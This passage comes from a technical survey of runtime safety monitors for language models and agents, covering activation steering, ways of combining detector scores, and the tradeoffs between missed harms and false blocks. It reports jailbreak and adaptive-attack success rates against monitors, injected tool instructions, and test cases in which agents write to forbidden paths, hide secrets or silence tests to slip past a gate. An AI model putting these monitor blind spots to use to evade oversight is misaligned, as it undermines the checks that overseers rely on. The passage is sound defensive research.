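Some researchers have therefore applied projection inside the language model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an *activation* or hidden state, and the distance between two activations can be measured. But engineers can't write down which activations are safe, as they can for wheel speeds, so the safe set has to come from labelled examples. Two activations that are close together may also lead to text with very different meanings.

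### Steering into a learned safe region

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) call their learned safe set the Safety Polytope. A polytope is a region with flat faces. Each face is a limit like the robot's x + y ≤ 2, but in a space with thousands of dimensions.

To learn the polytope's faces, the researchers ran three language models on prompts designed to break their safety training. They recorded the activations at layer 20 for every token (a word or part of a word) in the responses. If a response was harmful, they labelled all its tokens unsafe, including ordinary words such as "the". They then trained the polytope to keep the safe activations inside and the unsafe ones outside.

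For each token, the monitor pauses the model at layer 20 and checks the activation against every face of the safe region. If the activation is outside, the monitor tries to move it to the nearest point inside, then lets the model finish computing and choose its next token. Chen and colleagues don't solve this projection exactly. They take 100 small steps on a penalty version of the problem, so the final activation may still lie outside the region.

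The method departs from projection in another way for one model, Qwen2-1.5B. The formula includes a second term that favors activations further inside the polytope, and for this model its weight was 5,000, compared with 10 for the penalty on being outside. As written, the formula would push even safe activations deeper into the polytope, whereas a true projection would leave them unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tried both steering and refusing with the same polytope, which makes this the most useful comparison for designers. The refusing version changed the current token to "Sorry" as soon as the activation fell outside the polytope. The table shows success rates averaged over nine attack methods, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that measures how well a model answers ordinary questions.

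| Model | Attack success, no defence | Steering | Refusing | MMLU, no defence | Steering | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

Refusing stopped slightly more attacks on average than steering, but it cut Ministral-8B's MMLU score by more than half. MMLU questions are harmless, so most of that loss presumably came from false blocks. Steering used the same polytope, so it probably raised many of the same false alarms, but these had little visible effect because a small change to the activation usually left the model's answer intact.

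One serious failure doesn't show in the averages. An *adaptive attack*, which adjusts its prompts to the model it is attacking, succeeded in every attempt against Qwen2-1.5B with steering and in 90% of attempts with refusal. On Ministral-8B, it succeeded in 14% of attempts with steering and in none with refusal. The other eight attacks on Qwen2-1.5B succeeded less often with steering than with refusal, averaging about 0.8% and 1.7%.

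A multiple-choice exam is also a weak test for side effects, because the model only has to pick the right letter. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, steering raised Llama2-7B from 6.00 to 6.59 and Ministral-8B from 7.26 to 8.33, but lowered Qwen2-1.5B from 6.03 to 5.49. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the grading model, and these scores are not enough to conclude that steering improves conversation.

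The damage is clearer under attack, where Chen and colleagues report that steering often made the output incoherent, especially on Ministral-8B. Incoherent output doesn't help an attacker, so it counts as a successful defence. But for a user whose legitimate request resembles an attack, it could be worse than a refusal, which at least makes clear that the request was blocked. The low attack success rates therefore reflect both safe, useful answers and incoherent ones.

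A monitor that detects unsafe activations accurately may still correct them poorly. The researchers also trained an ordinary neural-network classifier on the same activations and used it for steering. On Llama2-7B, the classifier labelled 97.3% of test cases correctly, compared with 91.2% for the polytope. But GCG, an attack that searches for strings of text that break a model's safety training, succeeded 27.1% of the time against steering with the classifier, compared with 0.4% with the polytope and 30% with no defence. Besides separating safe activations from unsafe ones, a corrector has to move the unsafe ones to a place from which the model writes something acceptable.

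All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact numbers may not hold for current systems. Researchers have since also questioned the shape of the polytope, which is always convex and so cannot represent a region with a gap in it. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) reports that cone-shaped limits tend to work better for kinds of harm whose activations point in similar directions. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses neural networks to learn curved boundaries and then steers activations with the control barrier functions described above.

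### Capping a single direction

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) uses a simpler safe set with only one face. The paper studies the character a chatbot adopts, which is a helpful assistant by default. Some attacks instruct the chatbot to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. The researchers took the model's average activations when it answered normally and subtracted its average activations when it was fully playing other roles. The result is a direction in activation space, the *Assistant Axis*, with the ordinary assistant at one end and characters such as hermits and ghosts towards the other.

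*Activation capping* sets a minimum position on this axis. If h is the activation, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the minimum, the monitor replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. An activation at position 7 stays as it is, because 7 − 5 is positive and the minimum is therefore 0. An activation at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the monitor adds 2 × v and moves it to exactly 5. This is the same calculation as the robot's projection: it moves the point straight to the boundary and changes nothing else.

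The cap had to act on several layers at once to be useful. Lu and colleagues used eight layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. To set the minimum, they tested several percentiles of the positions in 912,000 sample responses and chose the 25th, which best balanced reducing harm and preserving ability. This minimum is close to the average position of the model's normal assistant responses, so the cap probably also moves many ordinary responses a little.

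In a related test of whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed every activation towards the assistant end, wherever it started. They used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without this steering, the attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering reduced harmful responses significantly and increased refusals only slightly. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when a prompt cast Llama as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

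Developers can also aim for similar answers through training. OpenAI's *safe-completions* approach, published in 2025, trains a model to give the most helpful answer it safely can instead of simply refusing. This changes the model before release, so it is not a runtime monitor.

Position on the Assistant Axis is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far a role moved the model from the assistant end and how often the model answered harmful questions. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but "demon" led to more harmful answers. A cap would correct both by about the same amount, even when a user wants a harmless story about an angel. In simulated conversations, models also drifted from the assistant end without any attack, when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.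 A cap would correct these shifts too, which might prevent harm in some conversations and make others stilted.

The minimum also depends on the language used to measure it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and compared each version with the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Spanish was closest at 0.911, and Swahili was furthest at 0.378. Two separate measurements in English agreed at 0.969 and two in Swahili at 0.886, so measurement noise explains little of the gap.

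They then placed each language's typical, unprompted state on the English axis. English was above the English minimum, and all 30 other languages were below it. A cap set in English would therefore leave the typical English answer unchanged but alter the typical answer in every other language, generally most in the languages with the least text online. This is the wrong-model problem again, but here the error falls on particular groups of users. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so they did not establish how much it would harm ordinary answers.

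One test of steering used a well-known role-play attack in nine languages. Strong steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the share of responses that gave clear help with a harmful request from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made only a small difference, lowering harmful help by a further 1.8 percentage points at the one strength where the difference was statistically significant. The direction of correction seems to carry over between languages better than the threshold does, so a designer could keep the English axis but might still need to set a separate minimum for each language.

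## Averaging warning signals versus giving each one a veto

A monitor with several detectors needs a rule for turning their outputs into one decision. It can add the outputs and refuse when the total reaches a threshold, or it can refuse as soon as any one detector fires. Only the first rule lets a low reading on one detector make up for a high reading on another.

### One total or several vetoes

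Suppose each detector i returns a risk mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the designer gives it a weight wᵢ. The weighted-sum rule refuses an action when

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is a weighted average. The veto rule has no total. It refuses when any single detector reaches its own threshold, as the fail-closed permission rule does when a check fails.

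Zabolotnii takes an example of the weighted sum from the documentation of TypeSafe, a vendor of AI evaluation software. The weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the software quarantines a message when the sum reaches 0.6. Messages in a band below 0.6 go to a human reviewer. Suppose the first detector rates a message 85% likely to be a request for someone's login details, and the other two find nothing. The score is 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, which is too low for either quarantine or human review, so the message passes.

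A more confident detector wouldn't change this, because even certainty about the first hazard adds only 0.45. With the first detector at 85%, the message is blocked only if another detector adds about 0.22, for example by rating the second hazard 73% likely. Certainty about both the second and third hazards gives 0.55, which is also too low to block the message. For yes-or-no signals, these settings amount to "block if the first detector fires and at least one other does too". Few designers would write that rule deliberately, but plausible weights and a threshold slightly above one half can easily produce it.

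TypeSafe's own guide to guardrails gives each hazard a separate threshold. Zabolotnii concludes that practitioners know the difference between averaging and vetoing but apply it inconsistently, though one vendor is weak evidence about practitioners in general. Research on human choice has long distinguished the same two kinds of rule. Someone choosing a flat may reasonably accept a long commute in return for low rent, because both are preferences. Safety conditions are different, since the absence of malware does not make a message that asks for a password safe.

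### When a weighted sum becomes a veto

For yes-or-no signals, where each mᵢ is 0 or 1, Zabolotnii proves that the two rules agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof takes three steps:

- If no detector fires, the sum is 0, which is below τ, so both rules permit the action.
- If τ is no higher than the smallest weight, any one firing detector brings the sum to at least τ, so both rules refuse.
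- If τ is higher than some weight wⱼ, consider a case where only detector j fires. The sum is wⱼ, which is below τ, so the weighted sum permits the action and the veto refuses it.

With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, any positive threshold up to 0.25 gives a veto, and 0.6 is far outside that range.

The proof holds only under four conditions. The weights must be positive, because a negative weight (for a trusted sender, say) could cancel a warning. The threshold must be positive, or the averaging rule would refuse actions that set off no detector. Both rules must use the same detectors. Each detector must also fire alone in at least one case, because the third step relies on such a case. If the detector with weight 0.25 fired only when the detector with weight 0.45 also fired, any threshold up to 0.30 would still match the veto.

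A weighted sum can be exactly as strict as a veto, but only at settings where the weights no longer affect any decision. A designer who wants that behaviour might as well write the veto directly, since a veto also records which detector caused each refusal.

### A test on 174 file changes

Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. In 87 cases the change contained a deliberate fault, and the other 87 were harmless changes of matching kinds. Of the faulty changes, 63 wrote to forbidden places, disguised a path, renamed tests or hid an encoded secret, and had to be blocked. The other 24 needed human review because they moved or disabled tests in folders the agent was allowed to change.

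The veto and the weighted sum use the same three yes-or-no signals, for file boundaries, secrets and tests. Zabolotnii ran the weighted sum with TypeSafe's example settings and again with the best settings found in hindsight. A fourth rule checked only whether the agent's stated path was permitted and the change was well formed.

| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
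|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Check of the stated path only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

At the example settings, the weighted sum caught only seven faulty changes. Each of these changes renamed test files in a way that set off two signals, for a score of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Every change that set off only one signal went through.

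The tuned version, with a threshold of 0.05, made the same decision as the veto in every case, including two false refusals of harmless encoded text that the secret detector wrongly flagged as a secret. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weight order and threshold, and the 30 that matched the veto were those with thresholds of 0.25 or less. Zabolotnii had first run the weighted sum only at the example settings, where it looked simply worse than the veto, but the wider search overturned that conclusion. The 30 in 114 depends on which combinations Zabolotnii chose to try, so it doesn't show how common this fault is in deployed scores.

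On the first run, the veto let through 7 of the 24 changes that needed review and refused 3 harmless ones. Its zeros came from a second run on the same cases, after Zabolotnii had improved the detectors, so they partly measure how well those improvements fit the cases that prompted them.

### Cases the gate's author did not write

The 124 cases mentioned earlier, 79 harmful and 45 harmless, give a fairer measure. An OpenAI model wrote them using only the written policy and a description of the three checks, without seeing the gate's code.

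The veto let through 35 of the 79 harmful changes and refused 1 of the 45 harmless ones. The tuned weighted sum made exactly the same decisions. With the example settings, the weighted sum let through 78 of the 79 harmful changes.

Zabolotnii then reviewed the 35 failures. Eleven contained placeholder passwords or keys, which the secret scanner ignores by design, and six weakened the checks inside a test, which the test detector was not designed to catch. Excluding those 17 leaves 62 harmful changes. Two more failures involved file links that the test setup had not created, and the gate refused both once the links existed. That leaves the 16 misses in 62 reported earlier, or 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 38%. These include the hidden credentials, the silenced tests, and one file path whose unusual characters made it resolve to a permitted folder. Because the person who built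 the gate also decided the exclusions, the unadjusted figure of 35 in 79, or 44%, is also relevant.

Of the 78 changes that passed at the example settings, 43 triggered a detector, but the weighted sum diluted its warning. The other 35 triggered no detector. Giving each detector a veto would stop the 43, but no way of combining signals can stop the 35, because there is no warning to combine. A team whose rule is already strict would therefore gain more from better detectors than from further work on the rule.

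Each case is an invented mechanism from a single domain, not a sample of what coding agents actually do, so these counts don't predict how often failures occur in use. One author designed the gate, the first set of cases and the comparison, and outsiders cannot rerun the test because the gate's code is private. The most important limit for comparing the two rules is that all the signals were yes-or-no. Real detectors usually return graded, noisy scores, and an average can use information in those scores that a yes-or-no signal discards.

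### Weak evidence that adds up

If every detector's reading is only slightly suspicious, no veto fires. Suppose a designer has five independent detectors and will accept false blocks on 2% of harmless actions. The designer can convert each reading to a *p-value*, the chance that a harmless action would produce a reading at least that suspicious on that detector. To keep the combined false-block rate at 2%, each detector can veto only at p-values below about 0.004, since 1 − 0.996⁵ ≈ 2%.

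Fisher's method pools the evidence instead. It multiplies the five p-values, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and calculates how often harmless actions would give a product that small. For two example actions, the table shows how often harmless actions would look as bad under each rule.

| Readings from five detectors | Judged by the smallest p-value | Judged by Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
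| 0.1 on all five | 41% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 on one, 0.5 on the other four | 0.5% | 3.6% |

With a limit of 2%, pooling catches the first action and misses the second, while the veto does the opposite.

Statistical theory supports both results. *TFisher Tests* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2018) explains that, given enough data, Fisher's method is the best way to combine p-values when all of them carry a signal. When only a tiny proportion do, it is best to use the smallest p-value alone. For cases between these extremes, Zhang and colleagues propose ignoring p-values above a cut-off and scoring the rest by how far they fall below it. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) likewise finds that each standard method is the most powerful test in some setting.

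Fisher's method also avoids part of the problem with the login-details message. If the one strong reading in the second row were 0.000001 instead of 0.001, Fisher's figure would drop to about 0.03%, and the pooled rule would trigger a refusal. The method uses logarithms, which have no upper limit, so extreme evidence from one detector can outweigh neutral readings from the rest. In the TypeSafe example, each probability can contribute at most its weight.

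*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested pooling on simulated intruders who stay below the threshold of every individual alarm. Each intrusion left three faint traces on one person's account or one service over a few hours, such as a login at an odd time, an unfamiliar device and a jump in the number of files read. Fixed attack signatures caught 25% of these intrusions. A method that accumulated the evidence for each person or service, giving rarer events more weight, caught 70% with 30 false alarms a day. When limited to 10 false alarms a day, it caught 37%, and the signatures caught none. Some other pooling methods caught nearly 90%, but with hundreds of false alarms a day.

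Voting can also combine weak detectors into a strong one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme on finding hidden backdoors in AI models, justifies its combined detectors with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If 11 independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right 92% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% with more detectors. The theorem assumes that the detectors make independent errors, which is hard to arrange when they learn from similar data.

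### Five scores for one photograph

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared rules for combining real, graded scores. Their system runs three detectors, which produce five scores, to judge whether an image is AI-generated. They tested it on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them real photographs.

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Flag if any score reaches 0.5 (a veto) | 71.9% |
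| Flag if the average reaches 0.5 | 87.1% |
| Best single score | 94.7% |
| Weighted combination fitted to labelled faces from the same collection | 98.2% |

The veto did badly because a false alarm from any detector was enough to trigger it. One detector alone misclassified 396 of the 1,000 real photographs as fake, and with the other detectors' errors added, the veto flagged more than half of the real photographs.

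This comparison puts the veto at some disadvantage, because all five scores had the same threshold of 0.5. When images were ranked by their highest score, a randomly chosen fake ranked above a randomly chosen real photograph 96% of the time, so a stricter threshold for the detector that fired too often would probably have recovered much of the loss. Plain averaging also did worse than the best single score, and pooling did better only after the researchers fitted the weights to similar images. That advantage may not carry over to other images. The real and fake faces had been compressed differently, and the detectors may have picked up on that difference. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither the single scores nor the system's own combined score was distinguishable from guessing.

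The system's pooled score also became unreliable when detectors failed. For a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the remaining one put the chance of AI generation at 1.9%, but the combined score was 99.85%. The model that combines the scores was trained on data with no missing values, and its defaults for them happened to favour "AI-generated". An earlier version of the software recorded a failed detector as 0, which counted as strong evidence that the image was real. The first fault produces false blocks and the second produces misses, both without raising an error.

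Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, separate from the model that combines the scores, that makes the system abstain unless at least two different detector designs have responded. The system therefore fails closed when too much evidence is missing and otherwise pools the scores it received. Counting designs matters more than counting scores because three of the five scores came from one design and disappeared together.

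### How industrial sensors vote

Engineers face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must agree before a chemical plant shuts itself down, or *trips*. In a one-out-of-two scheme, either sensor can trip the plant, so each has a veto. Two-out-of-two requires both sensors to agree, and two-out-of-three requires a majority. A weighted sum reproduces these schemes if each of n sensors has weight 1/n and the threshold is k/n, where k is the number of votes needed. With k = 1, the threshold equals the smallest weight, as Zabolotnii's result requires for a veto.

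A sensor can get stuck and stay silent in an emergency, which contributes to a missed trip, or it can signal an emergency that isn't there, which contributes to a needless one. Suppose each sensor gets stuck at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of τ (here a length of time, not a threshold). The chance that the sensor is stuck climbs from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next, so it averages about λτ/2.

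A one-out-of-two scheme misses an emergency only if both sensors are stuck. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. Two-out-of-two fails if either sensor is stuck, so its average chance of failure is twice that of a single sensor, or λτ. Two-out-of-three fails if both sensors in any of its three pairs are stuck, which gives 3 × (λτ)²/3 = (λτ)². These formulas appear in *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

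Let s be the rate at which one sensor gives a false signal and r the time it takes to repair it. One-out-of-two trips needlessly whenever either sensor gives a false signal, at a rate of 2s. The other two schemes trip needlessly only when a second sensor gives a false signal while the first is still awaiting repair. The table shows the formulas for their rates from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

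| Scheme | Chance of a missed trip | Example | Rate of needless trips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λτ/2 | 3.3% | s | One in 25 years |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)²/3 | 0.14% | 2s | One in 13 years |
| Two-out-of-two | λτ | 6.6% | 2s²r | One in 39,000 years |
| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² | 0.43% | 6s²r | One in 13,000 years |

The example figures come from Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy's guide to safety shutdown systems. They fit the formulas if λτ is 0.066, the trip rates are per hour and a repair takes about 72 hours.

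Compared with a single sensor, the veto cuts missed trips by a factor of more than 20 but doubles needless ones. Requiring both sensors to agree (two-out-of-two) nearly eliminates needless trips but doubles missed ones. The majority scheme reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor, but it needs a third sensor, misses three times as many emergencies as the veto, and trips needlessly three times as often as two-out-of-two.

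All these figures assume that sensors fail independently. The NTNU notes also give a version in which a fraction of faults affects every sensor at once, through causes such as a design flaw or a maintenance error. If that fraction is 10%, the veto's chance of a missed trip triples to about 0.45%. The majority scheme's rate of needless trips rises by a larger factor, from one in 13,000 years to about one in 250 years. AI detectors probably share more of their faults than well-separated sensors do, so adding another similar detector is likely to help less than the independent formulas imply.

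### One hazard or several

The comparison with sensors fails when a monitor's detectors look for different hazards, as they often do. A plant's three pressure sensors measure the same pressure, so if only one signals an emergency, it is most likely faulty. But an email that leaks a password need not also contain malware or planted instructions, so a single alarm is what a real leak would produce. Requiring two alarms out of three would let the leak through, as the threshold of 0.6 did with the request for login details.

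This suggests pooling the detectors that look for the same hazard and giving each hazard its own veto. Recent designs combine vetoes with scores in different ways. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents assess an access request, and a formula weights each assessment by the agent's stated confidence. A refusal from any agent in a core group overrides the formula, and if no agent responds, the system denies access. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) allows a weighted risk sum only after an action has met every hard constraint.

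*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, adds ten weighted scores into a total out of 100. It caps that total at 30 if any of three critical scores (security, faithful use of tools and keeping to the expected course of execution) falls below 30. Instruction integrity is one of the two most heavily weighted scores, on the grounds that a failure there invalidates every later stage, but it does not trigger the cap. An agent that fails badly only on instruction integrity can therefore still earn a respectable total.

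## What each design does to false negatives and false positives

Blocking doubtful actions reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the doubtful actions are harmful, how bad each kind of error is, and whether correcting actions instead of blocking them could avoid some errors of both kinds.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful and 9,900 acceptable. The evidence is ambiguous for 30 of the harmful actions and 495 of the acceptable ones. Among the clear cases, the monitor misses 7 of the 70 harmful actions and blocks 94 of the 9,405 acceptable ones. Those errors occur regardless of how the monitor handles ambiguous cases.

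The monitor can block all 525 ambiguous actions, allow them all, or correct them all. Suppose the corrections make 20 of the 30 harmful actions harmless and leave the other 10 as harmful as before. They also spoil 99 of the 495 acceptable actions, for instance by deleting a line that the recipient needed. In the table, L is the average loss from a miss, and c is the loss from a false block or a spoiled result.

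| Ambiguous actions | Misses | False blocks | Spoiled results | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 37 | 94 | 0 | 37L + 94c |
| Correct | 17 | 94 | 99 | 17L + 193c |
| Block | 7 | 589 | 0 | 7L + 589c |

Correcting instead of allowing prevents 20 misses and spoils 99 results, so it is better when L is more than about 5 times c (20L > 99c). Blocking instead of correcting prevents 10 more misses but adds 396 false blocks or spoiled results, so it is better when L is more than about 40 times c. Correcting is the best option between those two ratios. If no correction is available, blocking is better than allowing when L is more than 16.5 times c.

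For the plumber's invoice, a stolen payment costs $1,400 and a late one costs $50. The ratio is 28, which favours correcting. If a late payment cost $10, the ratio would be 140, which favours blocking.

These thresholds depend heavily on how common harmful actions are. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful and the other proportions stayed the same, both thresholds would rise about tenfold, to roughly 50 and 400. A gate that is worth using when attacks are frequent may therefore not be worth using when they are rare.

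Correcting can be the best option only if the share of harmful actions it neutralises (67% here) is larger than the share of acceptable actions it spoils (20%). If it neutralised only 10 of the 30 harmful actions, it would be the best option only at ratios between about 10 and 20.

The example also assumes that a spoiled result does as much harm as a false block. It may do more, because a refusal is visible and a missing line may not be. If a spoiled result did three times as much harm as a false block, correcting would be the least harmful option only at ratios between about 15 and 20. A gate that can ask the user, as in Chow's rule, would add another option with its own drawback.

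### Counting the harm that a correction leaves

Counting every harmful action that the monitor changed as "caught" leaves out 10 harmful actions that went ahead and 99 spoiled results. Correcting therefore seems better than both blocking and allowing, with 7 misses, the same as blocking, and 94 false blocks, the same as allowing.

A refusal prevents the whole action, so counting misses and false blocks describes it fairly well. A correction may prevent all of the harm, some of it or none, so it needs a third measure, the harm that remains. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a measure for vision systems in drones and cars. *Safety gain* is the hazard that the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is what remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work lost. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the system's hazard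 without a monitor, so any harm the monitor doesn't remove is still counted.

If each harmful action in the example counts as one unit of hazard, blocking removes 93 units and leaves 7, while correcting removes 83 and leaves 17. Guerin and colleagues also allow for some errors being more serious than others, since failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is less likely to cause harm than failing to detect one in the road.

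Soft projection can leave part of an action's harm in place. When the projecting monitor trims a thief's transfer from $1,400 to $1,000, about 71% of the loss remains. If each of the 20 "neutralised" actions in the worked example still did a fifth of its original harm, the residual hazard would rise from 17 to 21, and correcting would have the lowest total cost only at cost ratios between about 6 and 28.

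*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the three measures to a vision model for landing aircraft. The model made errors on roughly 20% of the test images. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. A substantial hazard therefore remained, and the system also lost a good deal of useful work.

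### A curve that no rule can beat

A gate's decisions can only be as good as its evidence. In the worked example, each action falls into one of three groups based on the evidence. These groups occur at different rates among harmful and acceptable actions.

| Evidence | Share of harmful actions | Share of acceptable actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks harmful | 63% | 0.95% | 66 |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 5% | 6 |
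| Looks acceptable | 7% | 94% | 0.07 |

The statisticians Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule first blocks the group with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless actions. Blocking only the actions that look harmful gives a miss rate of 37% and a false-block rate of 0.95%. Also blocking the ambiguous actions lowers the miss rate to 7% but raises the false-block rate to 5.95%. Blocking a random share of the ambiguous actions gives points on the straight line between these two points. A designer who wants a miss rate of 20% must therefore accept a false-block rate of at least 3.8%.

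Ray applies this result to agent monitors. For a single decision, no rule, combination of rules or extra layer of software can do better than the curve without better evidence, which can move the curve. Failing closed when in doubt moves the operating point along the curve towards fewer misses and more false blocks.

Ray's limit covers only blocking and allowing, so correcting can produce fewer errors without breaking it. With 17 misses, a gate that only blocks or allows would produce at least 424 false blocks, while correcting produces 94 false blocks and 99 spoiled results. Correcting doesn't distinguish harmful actions from acceptable ones any better. It helps only if the same change does more damage to harmful actions than to acceptable ones. If it spoiled two-thirds of the acceptable actions, the same share as it neutralises of the harmful ones, false blocks and spoiled results would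 total 424, and correcting would have no advantage.

A score can respond to the wrong fact. Some guardrails measure how strongly outside text influenced an action and treat strong influence as a sign of attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of score on 24 cases. In one, the user authorises a transfer to Alice, and either the user or a legitimate banking tool supplies her account number, but the transfer is the same. In all 24 cases, both of the models used to calculate the score rated the action as more like an attack when the required detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did.

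At a threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions, the score missed 75% of unauthorised ones with one model and 62.5% with the other. A stricter threshold for the first model caught 75% of the unauthorised actions but also flagged 62.5% of the authorised ones. Flagging 62.5% of all actions at random would have caught 62.5% of the unauthorised ones, so at that setting the score was only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold doesn't add the missing information about whether the user authorised the action.

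Ray tested giving that fact to the judge (the model that scores each action). Ray made 123 pairs in which the action and instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with half a billion. Extra evidence cannot make the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may fail to use it.

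A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how a judge performs at the low false-block rates that matter. Researchers often report the *AUC*, which is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful case above a random acceptable one. Three of Ray's judges had AUCs of about 0.81 but performed differently at those rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar finding from PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four sets of agent tasks. Ranking cases well did not guarantee useful first alerts when false alarms had to be rare.

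The curve also depends on the kind of harm. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for recognising harmful content, caught 85% of violations in a set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, with 9% false blocks. On instructions from a benchmark of attacks against agents, it caught 54%, with 10% false blocks.

### How errors add up over many steps

As calculated earlier, 20 independent harmful attempts have a 64% chance of getting at least one past a gate with a 5% miss rate.

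Ray's formula also covers tasks where only some steps are harmful. If a share q of the steps is harmful, the miss rate is β and there are H steps, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

If q is 1%, as in the worked example, and the miss rate is 5%, the chance of at least one miss in an ordinary 20-step task is about 1%. The 64% figure applies to a persistent attacker who attempts an unsafe action at every step.

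If errors are dependent, the chance of at least one miss can be higher or lower than 64%. If a single weakness in the judge lets through all 20 harmful steps or none of them, the chance stays at 5%, but an attacker who finds the weakness can get all 20 through. At the other extreme, if no two misses occurred in the same task, the chance would be 20 × 5%, or 100%.

False blocks add up in the same way. Allowing the ambiguous actions in the worked example gives a false-block rate of 0.95%, so a harmless 20-step task has about a 17% chance of at least one false block. Blocking them raises the false-block rate to about one harmless action in 17, and the chance of at least one false block in the task to about 71%.

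### Choosing a threshold from examples

A designer can limit misses by setting the threshold with harmful examples that were not used to train the judge. *Conformal calibration* gives a guarantee even when the distribution of scores is unknown. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to control many kinds of error, including misses.

Suppose the designer has n harmful examples and wants a miss rate of at most δ. At each possible threshold, m of the examples would get through. The designer picks the most lenient threshold for which

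(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen harmful action as a miss. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the threshold can let at most 4 of them through. With only 17, even a threshold that lets none through gives 1/18, or 5.6%, which is above the target, so the monitor has to block everything to satisfy the guarantee.

This happened in Ray's main test, in which 23 judges scored 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the data in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Each half held only 17 or 18 attackers' goals, but a 5% target needs at least 19, so all 23 judges blocked everything. The result shows how many examples the method needs, but it isn't evidence that the judges were useless.

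With a target miss rate of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1.0% of attackers' goals but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the statistical uncertainty extended to 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that it met the target. The judges saw only the text of each request or goal, not the surrounding conversation or tool results, so these rates may not apply to real tool calls.

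A gate can meet a guarantee against misses and still block too many acceptable actions to be useful. Ray tested judges of different quality on the 60 tool calls, with a 10% target for misses. All three met the target on average, but the half-billion-parameter model, which was barely better than guessing, did so by blocking everything. The 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58% of the acceptable actions, and the 7-billion-parameter model blocked 3%.

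Long tasks require many more examples. To keep the chance of a miss below 5% over 20 steps, Ray divides the 5% by 20, which gives a target of 0.25% per step. The formula then requires at least 399 harmful examples. If the designer has recordings of whole tasks, the same method can set one threshold for the whole task, without the division.

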